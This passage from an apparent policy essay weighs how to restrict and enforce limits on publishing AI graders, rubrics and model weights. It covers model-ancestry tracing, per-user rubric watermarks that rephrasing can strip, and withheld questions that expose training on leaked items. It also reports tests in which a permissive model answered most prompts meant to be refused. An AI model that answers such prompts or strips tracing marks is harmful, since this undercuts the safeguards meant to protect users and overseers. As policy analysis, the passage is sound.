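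Vetting also favours people with a reputation. A group with a record in safety research can satisfy SecureBio's condition, but a student with a new idea has no record yet. Shutting out some good researchers is probably worth it for dangerous biological questions. It's much harder to justify for a reward model that rates chat answers, because the danger is small and much of the benefit comes from many people looking for faults.

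### Enforcing a rule on a short script or a text file

Any rule on publication has to take effect before the first release. Casper and colleagues note that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and that OpenAI has no reliable way to withdraw the existing copies. Hosting sites can remove a banned model when they recognise it, but they already struggle to find models that break their policies. Checking whether one suspected pair of models is related takes little compute, but tracing the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Those methods also don't yet handle models merged from several parents or models whose origins have been deliberately hidden.

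A ban on text is harder to enforce than a ban on weights. The tracing methods compare models' parameters or behaviour, and a rubric has neither. A site can block exact copies of a file, but changing a few words gets around the block. Answer-checking scripts are even harder to control, because a programmer or a language model can write an equivalent without seeing the banned version. Two scripts that do the same simple job may also look alike by chance, so similarity would be weak evidence of copying.

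If only approved users receive a file, its owner can also add hidden marks and decoy records to help trace a leak, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest. For example, the owner of a rubric with 23 criteria could write each criterion in two equivalent ways and give every user a different combination. That allows about 8 million versions, so the owner could identify the source of an exact leaked copy. But the user could remove the mark by asking a language model to rephrase the rubric. The owner could also withhold some questions from everyone, as SecureBio does. A model that does much better on the circulated questions than on the withheld ones has probably trained on the circulated ones, though the owner still wouldn't know who leaked them.

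The effect of a national rule also depends on what other countries and developers do. In Marshall and colleagues' tests of 52 models, the most permissive one gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse for ordinary users. Adding more models raised the total only to 388. The tests measured willingness to answer, not accuracy, but they illustrate how one lenient source can undo much of the caution of others. A published grader is even more convenient, because users don't need to go back to its maker after the first download.

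Enforcement is more realistic for graders that are hard to recreate. Bloomfield and colleagues consider data controls promising partly because producing biological data takes money and expertise, so a regulator has fewer people to deal with. The same applies to results from costly experiments, expert answers to hazardous questions and the weights of closed frontier models. Withholding a grader would also make the most difference in these cases, because outsiders could not easily replace it. By contrast, a ban on answer-checking scripts would delay a trainer by only an afternoon, and a government would have to monitor ordinary programming to enforce it.
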